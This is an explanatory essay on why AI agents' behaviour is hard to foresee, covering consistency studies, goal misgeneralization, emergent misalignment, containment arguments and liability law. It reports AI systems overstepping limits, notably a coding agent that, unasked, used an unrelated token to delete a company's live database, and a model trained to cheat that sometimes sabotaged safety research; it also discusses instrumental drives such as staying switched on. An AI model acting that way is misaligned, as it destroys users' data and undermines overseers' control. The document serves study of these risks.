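Consistency also depends a good deal on the type of task. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 got 79.5% of the airline tasks right, with an outcome consistency of 0.83. Its broader consistency score, which also covers the steps it took and the resources it used, was 0.84. Princeton's *Agent* page for the same model gives a broader score of only 0.61 on the more open-ended benchmark. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

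Judging only whether a run passed or failed can hide much variation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of AI agents that place medical orders, reports that when one Llama model drew its outputs at random, the content of the orders differed in 28 of 43 sets of runs with identical set-ups. The medication differed in five sets and the dose in three. Across all the set-ups tested, 38 sets contained differing orders but received the same verdict on every run, and in 36 of them the agent failed all five runs. The Princeton formula would give each of those 36 sets a perfect 1, even though the agent's orders varied between runs.

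Rabanser and colleagues partly cover this by also comparing the actions agents took in each run. They found that agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run, but the order varied more, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when".

### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look only at errors and ask how much of the error is the same every time. They divide it into two parts:

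error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the results scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a robot should stop level with a door, but stops 14 cm past it on half its trips and 2 cm past it on the rest. The average is 8 cm, so bias² is 64. Each stop is 6 cm from that average, so the variance is 36. The total error is 100, and the error-incoherence is 36%. An engineer could correct the 8 cm by moving the target, but that would not reduce the scatter.

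The researchers applied versions of this formula to multiple-choice questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. The longer Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, attempts that ran longer than usual were more incoherent than shorter ones.

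Longer reasoning may not itself cause incoherence. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, most became slightly less incoherent. An unusually long attempt may just be a sign that the model has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent than those of smaller models, or about as inconsistent, though this trend was noisy. A larger model can therefore be right more often overall while its errors on hard questions are more difficult to predict.

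Averaging up to 32 answers from one model reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number averaged, but left the bias unchanged. This is practical for a diagnosis, since a computer can produce 32 opinions before anyone acts on them. It doesn't help a robot moving through a corridor, because the robot can't average 32 attempts at a trip before making it.

Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The first claim has better support, because their tests had clear right answers and they did not think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. They accept that if it had, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

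### Whether choosing sub-goals adds randomness or magnifies it

A deterministic machine's current sub-goal is part of its complete state, so the same state and inputs must lead to the same next sub-goal, however many the machine has already set itself. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for language models on their server. If two runs begin in the same state, they produce the same first token, which leaves them in the same state again, so every later token matches too. The researchers tested only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test. When an agent writes out its plan as text, the proof covers the plan too, until a tool or a screen returns something different.

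Designers can add randomness to the choice of steps. For example, they might have a robot try an unfamiliar route on one trip in a hundred so that it can learn from the result. But a robot can pick its own routes without this randomness.

Choosing sub-goals can turn small differences in input into large differences in behaviour. Suppose the robot scores the ramp at 0.5001 and the lift at 0.5000, and takes the ramp. A slightly brighter corridor could make the lift score higher, and the robot would then spend the next five minutes in a different part of the building, meeting different doors and people.

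Bjarnason and colleagues traced a case like this in a coding agent running at temperature 0. The agent had to change part of the web framework Django, and in two runs its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, it wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. The agent's freedom to choose where to look did not cause the difference at the 94th token, which presumably came from the server's arithmetic, but it allowed that difference to determine whether the run succeeded.

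Runs are also more likely to diverge on longer tasks. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, 90% of pairs will still match after 10 steps, but only 13% after 200. An agent that can work for hours without checking with anyone will therefore vary more between runs than one that stops after each step, even if no single step is more random.

However, many differences between runs never grow. Yagubyan ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools the agents used and 0.69 for the details they entered, such as search terms and dates. Variation in the choice of tools was linked to success, while variation in the details had no significant link. The half of the results with more consistent tool choices was correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the other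 half. For example, an agent can usually find the same email with a differently worded search, but it can't find the email if it never opens the inbox.

The same study offers some evidence about how freedom affects an agent's consistency. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as a request for help in preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and left the agent to work out what needed doing. On those tasks the similarity of the details was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the others, and the agents' choice of tools also varied more. Every run involved a random draw at the same temperature, but the draw had more effect on what the agents did when they had more to decide.

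## Whether the sub-goals of a learning system can be foreseen

People can often foresee the kind of sub-goal a learning system will adopt, but rarely the exact one. An engineer who has never visited the clinic can predict that the parcel robot will look for a charger when its battery runs low, since it can't deliver anything without power. She is much less likely to predict that it will hold a fire door open. Variation between runs is only a small part of the difficulty, because a robot that behaved identically every time would still surprise her if she had never thought about fire doors.

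### How a program discovers a doorway

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a reusable step in a task an *option*, a term that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined in 1999. An option has three parts: the set I of states in which it may start, the rule π for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability β(s) that it ends on reaching state s.

In a simple example, two square rooms of 25 cells each sit side by side, separated by a wall with a one-cell doorway in the middle. An agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts somewhere in the left room and gets a reward for reaching a target in the right room. The start and target change from trip to trip, and nobody tells the agent that the doorway matters.

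At first the agent wanders. As it improves, it can count how many of its successful trips passed through each cell. Every successful trip passes through the doorway and the cells on either side. A far corner lies on a direct route only if the trip starts or ends there, which happens about once in 25 trips. A program that looks for cells common to successful trips will therefore pick out the doorway or a cell next to it. Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto published a method of this kind in 2001.

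The agent can now build an option for reaching the doorway. In this option, I is the 25 cells of the left room, π moves the agent one cell closer to the doorway, and β is 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Splitting the trip at the doorway makes the search much smaller. The trip from one far corner to the other takes 14 moves with four choices at each, so there are 4^14, or about 268 million, possible sequences. The split leaves two searches of 4^7 sequences each, or 32,768 in total. Practical learning methods don't try every sequence, but they benefit from splitting the trip too.

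Anyone with the floor plan could have predicted before training began that the doorway would become a sub-goal, but not which of the 15 equally short routes from the far corner the agent would take to reach it. So a sub-goal can be easier to foresee than the actions that lead to it, provided the forecaster knows the building. If staff leave open a loading hatch that the engineer doesn't know about, the hatch may become the sub-goal instead.

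### Plans written in words

An agent built on a language model has no fixed list of cells to choose from. A control program sends the model the task, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model generates text that names a tool to use and often includes a plan. The control program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program stops the process.

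Suppose the receptionist asks an office agent to book a meeting room, and the calendar returns an error because the agent's account lacks permission. The error gives the agent a sub-goal that was not in her request, which is to get permission. It might ask her for help, send a request to the administrator, or search the computer for somebody else's password. A designer could have predicted permission errors and, with some thought, listed these three responses, but could not have listed every response, because the model can write down any step that people can describe in words.

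### Means that suit many ends

Some sub-goals can be predicted without knowing the final goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that very different goals would lead a capable machine to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources. For example, a robot that is switched off can't deliver parcels, play chess or look for new drugs, so staying on would help it achieve any of these goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed Omohundro's idea under the name *instrumental convergence*.

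A simple case shows how an observer can forecast a system's sub-goals without knowing its final goal. A robot carrying a parcel reaches a fork where the left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor leads to a lobby with nine. If the parcel is equally likely to be for any of the ten rooms, an observer who knows nothing else should expect the robot to turn right nine times in ten. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues used similar logic to prove that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep more possibilities open. Such forecasts are especially useful for learning systems because nobody can determine their goals by inspecting their weights.

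But the argument identifies what would help a machine, which may differ from what the machine will do. A lift would run more reliably with its own generator, but it has no means of getting one, and training never gave it any tendency to try. The argument is also little help in predicting which methods a machine will use. Access to a locked calendar helps the agent with the booking whether it asks for permission or takes a password, but only taking the password is a problem.

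Omohundro, Bostrom and others make the standard prediction that a rational machine won't change its final goal, because doing so would work against the goal it has now. Totschnig argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that this prediction rests on questionable assumptions about goals, and that a machine with a general understanding of the world and itself might well revise its final goal as it develops. He presents this as a possibility in principle, not a forecast about present systems. A more ordinary reason to doubt the prediction for learning systems is that training can change a machine's goals without the machine choosing the change.

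### When a sub-goal becomes the goal

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes how a machine with a learning process similar to that of humans may start to pursue its sub-goals for their own sake. In humans, whatever reliably predicts a reward tends to become rewarding in itself, which is how people come to pursue money.

Herd and colleagues point out that fixing the final goal by hand, and making the machine calculate everything else from it, creates another problem. A machine that keeps learning also keeps revising its picture of the world, and so may reinterpret the fixed goal. A machine built to make people happy might conclude that forcing heroin on them would work better. Sub-goals that have value of their own give some protection against this, just as a Christian who loses his faith may go on helping the poor, although he first did it for religious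 reasons. A designer who prevents sub-goals from gaining their own value therefore makes reinterpretation of the final goal more likely, and vice versa.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear case in a video game. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned it no reward.

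Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

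A success rate can make the mistake look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

These mistakes were partly foreseeable. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so anybody who noticed this could have named both as goals the agent might learn. Other researchers had proposed the key-and-chest test in 2019 and a similar maze test in 2020, before Langosco and colleagues ran them.

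It is harder to predict which of the possible goals a system will learn. In one of the maze experiments, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials in which the red line did not block its way. The training reward fitted colour and shape equally well, so nobody could have predicted this preference from the reward alone.

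The ambiguity can be easy to remove once someone has spotted it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training on levels with coins scattered over the last fifth. But designers have to know which feature to vary. If 20 yes-or-no features always occur in the same combination during training, the machine might later meet any of 2^20 (more than a million) combinations, and the training data don't show which ones matter.

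### A result that surprised the experts

In 2025 researchers found a much stranger effect of training, which they call *emergent misalignment*. One of them, Owain Evans, described the work on the podcast AXRP (2025). His team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis.

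The model trained on insecure code gave seriously bad answers 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on a selected set. The original model almost never did. When the team trained a model on the same requests but with secure code, the effect almost disappeared. The team found the effect by accident while testing whether models can describe their own habits, after noticing that the model trained on insecure code rated itself as badly aligned.

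Evans said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the team had asked people to predict the result without telling them what had happened, and that those people did not expect it. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it. This is good evidence that the result surprised people in the field, but Evans called the exercise "a little survey", and it can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong about training in general.

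The kind of change that leads a model to choose a bad dinner guest can also affect what an agent does on a job. Evans described an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during otherwise realistic training. When researchers used the model to help with safety research on a real codebase, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. An engineer who knew about the cheating might have expected more cheating but would have had little reason to expect sabotage.

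Later work has both confirmed and complicated the finding. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on medical, financial and sports examples gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the correction depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unclear why such narrow training has such broad effects.

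### Forecasting the effects of training

Researchers have since tried to make these effects predictable. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They pushed three models towards one trait at a time and measured how the others changed. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target trait.

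Some of the side effects were unwelcome. When the researchers trained models on examples of cooperation, all three became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and punitiveness also rose. A company that wanted a more cooperative assistant would probably not think to check for either effect. Training a model to claim that it is sentient often made it more power-seeking.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects from a description of the experiment. It got the direction right 64% of the time, and the models about to be trained were right 60% of the time when they forecast their own changes. Claude's best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order. Running the same training on the other two models gave a forecast with a correlation of 0.71. Trying the training on another model still seems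 to be a better guide than reasoning about it.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular pattern. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on another, such as do-it-yourself repairs. For each pair of subjects, the two rates roughly followed one line across all the models:

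Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time on the subject it was trained on should give it about 31% of the time on the new one. If the rate on the trained subject rises to 84%, the rate on the new one should rise to about 62%.

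The researchers tested the line as a forecast by fitting it to four models and using it to predict the fifth. The median R², a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for excessive flattery. The forecasts were better for some models than others. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The researchers could also change the slope for unsafe advice by choosing which layers to train. Bad behaviour generally spread less when they trained only a model's last three layers than when they trained only its first three.

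*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So an effect that surprised almost everyone in 2025 was partly predictable by the end of 2026. But all these methods require someone to choose what to measure. For example, the link between medicine and home repairs is useful only to a developer who has already thought to ask about home repairs.

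### What no program can decide about every program

Some writers argue that it is impossible in principle to know for certain what a machine will do, however much researchers learn about training. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

If a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input, we could use it to write another program, D. D would read the text of any program and use H to determine whether that program stops when it reads its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D would run forever, and if H's answer is "runs forever", D would stop. H's answer would therefore be wrong when D reads its own text, so H cannot exist.

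In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about behaviour. Under *Rice's theorem*, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose, for example, that a checker could tell whether any robot program would ever open a fire door. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a simulation with no access to the doors, then opens a fire door. The new program opens the door if and only if P stops. The checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing proved no program can do in every case.

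Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues applied the same construction to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagined a containment program that would determine whether an AI was going to harm people and, if so, stop it. To be right in every case, it would have to judge programs that run an arbitrary calculation and then harm people. That would require knowing whether the calculation ever ends, so no containment program can be right about every machine.

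The usual reply is that a result about all programs does not stop anyone from verifying a particular one. We can see without a general method that a robot program whose only instruction is "stop" will never open a fire door. In 2009 a team in Australia verified a far more complex program, proving that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. A checker can also work reliably if it is allowed to answer "don't know". It will reject some safe machines, but a manufacturer can build one that it accepts.

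Real machines also have finite memory, whereas the theorems assume unlimited memory. If a deterministic machine with finite memory receives no new inputs, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle running it for long enough would show whether it stops. This is little help in practice, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

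I think the reply succeeds against the strongest reading of the 2021 argument.

Alfonseca's theorem applies to word processors as much as to superintelligent machines, so it doesn't by itself show that a machine is beyond control. But learning systems are still hard to verify. The seL4 team had code that people had written and a precise specification to compare it with. A trained network has no readable rules, and nobody knows how to write a precise specification for an aim such as "do not harm people".

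Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by verifying a smaller program. If every command to the robot's door-opening arm has to pass through a short piece of code that blocks commands to open fire doors, engineers can verify that code without understanding how the robot plans. The code blocks these commands whatever sub-goal produced them. It doesn't stop the robot from parking in the doorway, which designers would have to foresee and prevent separately.

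### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, published a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to fix this, but it tried to do so by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday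 morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, gives the same main events. It says the agent took the deletion to be "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular uses, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone, but Railway later recovered all the data.

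When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. Futurism rightly warns against relying on it, since a model's explanation of its behaviour may not describe the actual cause. The commands and their results are better evidence, and they are enough for examining who could have foreseen each step.

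| Step | Who was best placed to foresee it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to fix the credential problem itself | Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS | Companies sell and buy coding agents to get past obstacles |
| It looks for another token | Cursor and Anthropic | Access is useful for almost any computing task |
| The token allows it to delete live data | Railway | Railway designed the permissions |
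| The deletion takes effect at once | Railway | Its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but this route did not |
| The agent deletes this volume on this afternoon | Nobody | It depended on one error message and one forgotten file |

The general type of harm was well known by then. Vanlightly had already discussed how Replit's agent deleted a production database during a code freeze and how Google's Gemini tool deleted a user's files. Sutter's *Poll* lists the unexpected deletion of production data among the agent failures he regularly hears about. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails against commands that could "alter or destroy production environments", so the company had plainly thought of the danger. Five months later, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in less than two minutes.

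In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had breached another company's systems during a security evaluation. There were early signals in this case too, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they could have triggered an earlier response.

In the PocketOS case, the relevant knowledge was spread across several companies. Crane knew where the token was but says he did not know what it could do. Railway, which did know, was unaware that the token was stored in a file an agent could access. According to Crane, even Railway's chief executive first responded that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

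Nobody needed to predict the agent's exact plan to prevent the loss. Railway has since given deletions by this route the same 48-hour delay as deletions on its dashboard. The delay would have protected PocketOS whatever the agent's reason for deleting the volume. Railway could have introduced it before April, because it had already foreseen that people delete things by mistake.

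## Whether the law treats unpredictable harm as foreseeable

Courts usually treat a harm as foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of that type, even if nobody could have predicted the events that led to it. Much of the harm that learning machines cause passes this test, including the deletion of live data at PocketOS. The test is harder to apply when a machine causes a type of harm that nobody has seen before, and some laws don't use it.

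### A lamp, a vat and a burning harbour

In a claim for *negligence*, the victim has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. The defendant can still avoid liability if no reasonable person would have foreseen harm of that type.

The standard British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In Edinburgh in 1958, Post Office workers went on a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside. It fell down the hole and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The explosion was too unlikely for anyone to have anticipated, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still ruled for the boy. It reasoned that the workers should have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and that the explosion was an unexpected way for that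 to happen.

A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, the English Court of Appeal ruled against an injured factory worker. A cement lid had slipped into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned him. A splash was foreseeable, but the eruption came from a chemical reaction that nobody at the factory could have known about. Both victims suffered burns from an obvious source of heat. The results differ largely because the judges described the danger more broadly in one case than in the other, and no rule determines how broad the description should be.

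Lawyers would have the same argument if the parcel robot held a fire door open and smoke injured a patient. Her lawyer would describe the cause as an obstructed fire door, a danger that every building manager knows about. The manufacturer's lawyer would describe it as a robot teaching itself to wait in a doorway it had never encountered. The patient's description seems more likely to win, because smoke passes through an open fire door whatever the robot's reason for standing there.

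Emergent misalignment is more like the vat case. In 2024, a developer whose model turned hostile after training on insecure code could have said that nobody knew of such an effect. That excuse has been much weaker since researchers published the effect in 2025. A victim could try to describe the earlier danger as "the model might do something bad", but a description that broad would make every harm foreseeable.

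The law can treat harm as foreseeable even when the risk is slight. In 1951 the ship Wagon Mound leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set the oil alight. The owners of the damaged wharf lost their case in 1961 because the trial judge had found that those responsible for the ship could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of two other ships damaged in the fire won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, the Wagon Mound's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

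The American judge Learned Hand expressed this kind of comparison as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P becomes the reduction. The sensor described earlier would prevent serious injuries at £2,500 each, so leaving it out is careless if the average serious injury costs more than that. The calculation works even if nobody can predict a single one of the robot's actions, but it does need a usable estimate of P, which makers of machines that keep learning may not have.

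### Liability without carelessness

*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness, but foreseeability often still matters. English law makes people strictly liable when certain dangerous things escape from their land. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled for years seeped underground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords nevertheless ruled for the tannery, because nobody could have foreseen this type of damage when the spills happened.

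| Rule | What the victim has to prove | Where foreseeability comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | A reasonable person would have foreseen that type of harm |
| Defective design, in many US states | A reasonable alternative design would have been safer | Only foreseeable risks count |
| Escape of a dangerous thing, in England | The thing escaped and did damage | The type of damage must be foreseeable, but the escape need not be |
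| Defective product, in the EU | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the harm | The maker can usually escape if nobody could have discovered the defect |

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Contract law has a similar problem when programs make bargains that no person has seen. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

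Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and traded on it through a program called Quoter. Quoter did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means constantly placing buy and sell orders so that customers always have somebody to trade with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to Quoter. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders in the market where customers traded Ether for Bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over the next six days. The exchange's software then used the few that remained to calculate that two customers might not be able to repay the Ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

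That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one Ether, so that the program could keep running if the exchange had too few orders. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold roughly 309 Ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the going rate, it would have received about 12.

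Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although a completed order was "irreversible" under its terms. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But no one at B2C2 knew about these trades until after they were completed.

At trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) found no earlier case that decided whose knowledge counts, or at what time, when computers do the trading. Quoine suggested imagining that the traders had met on an exchange floor that day, where B2C2 would surely have noticed the error. The trial judge and the majority on appeal rejected this as artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without people.

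The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew. Both sides' programs were deterministic, and the majority reasoned that such a program generally does only what its programmer has told it to do, so the best evidence of what B2C2 knew was Boonen's state of mind. The trial judge had focused on when Boonen wrote the code. The majority extended the period up to the moment of the trades, to cover a programmer who later learned of a mistake and let the program exploit it.

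The majority did not expect Boonen to have foreseen this particular mistake. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon wrote, "Programmers are not expected to be prophets." The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such mistakes. This reasoning resembles that in the manhole case because it concerns the type of mistake rather than its details.

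Boonen knew that orders on the exchange might run out, but he thought a sale at the fallback price unlikely. He had chosen that price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the customers' mistake. They also held that the customers were really mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2.

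One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 showed what it thought in an email to Quoine the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades because doing so would not have harmed B2C2 or anybody else.

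Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 had done nothing to earn 250 times the market price. But the majority's rule lets traders rely on a completed trade at once. The majority judges pointed out that the parties could have bargained for a right to review trades afterwards and had not. Mance replied that judges developed the law of mistake for people whose contracts had failed to provide for a problem.

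### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses the question they left open of whose state of mind counts when a non-deterministic AI makes a contract with no person involved at the time.

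The programmer's state of mind matters if a person chose the rule that produced the price, so determinism may be the wrong test. The court defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and then put this "another way", as a program that cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. Boonen's program fits both descriptions, but a trained network with frozen weights and no random step fits only the first, and its programmer may never have thought about the price it quotes. If Boonen had made his program choose at random between 9 and 10 bitcoin, it would not have been deterministic, but his state of mind would have been just as relevant.

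SCL's *Explainable machine learning* likewise doubts that the programmer's knowledge is the right test for a decision made by machine learning. It quotes the UK Supreme Court's confident remark, in a 2018 patent case, that judges who can identify the "governing mind" of a corporation will be able to do the same for robots. Identifying a corporation's governing mind usually means finding a person who made or approved a decision, but there may be no such person when a machine has learned its behaviour.

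The Singapore majority also counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". Suppose a firm's purchasing agent learns that a supplier's website shows absurdly low prices for a minute after it restarts each night, and begins buying then. Nobody programmed it to do this. If the owner notices in March and leaves the agent running, she knows about the mistake from March onwards. Refusing to look wouldn't protect her, because courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. If she honestly never notices, the majority's approach might let her keep the bargains, but Mance's test would not, because any reasonable buyer shown those prices would recognise a mistake.

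### The EU's new rules on defective products

For injuries to people, the European Union has chosen a liability test based on the machine's safety rather than anyone's state of mind. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Under both laws, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product even if it was not careless. The new directive expressly includes software, whether installed or used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

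A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. If Matthias's lift injures somebody in the EU, its manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the lift changed its own settings.

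The 1985 law let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. A maker of learning machines could often have used this defence, since a robot might learn to block fire doors only after it was sold. The new directive removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, even if it never does. If it sells the robot with no means of updating it, the defence may still apply.

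Learning can also affect the deadline for claims, which is normally ten years after the product goes on the market. A "substantial modification" restarts that period, and according to the preamble, continuous learning can produce one. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the original risk assessment and it creates or increases a danger.

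The main defence left to a manufacturer is the *development risk defence*, which excludes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is much stricter than one based on what the company itself knew, because a published finding from anywhere in the world may count. It also covers knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. Suppose a company releases a model in 2027, researchers discover a dangerous effect of its type of training in 2028, and the model injures somebody in 2029. If the company could still have updated the model, it can't rely on the state of knowledge in 2027. Member states may also remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old law.

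Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can explain what a network did. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

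The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A patient who inhaled smoke could claim, but PocketOS could not, because it is a company and lost business data. The executive who missed his meeting could not claim either, because he lost only money.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of its law in September 2025. If a state is late, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim can't ordinarily enforce the directive itself against a private company.

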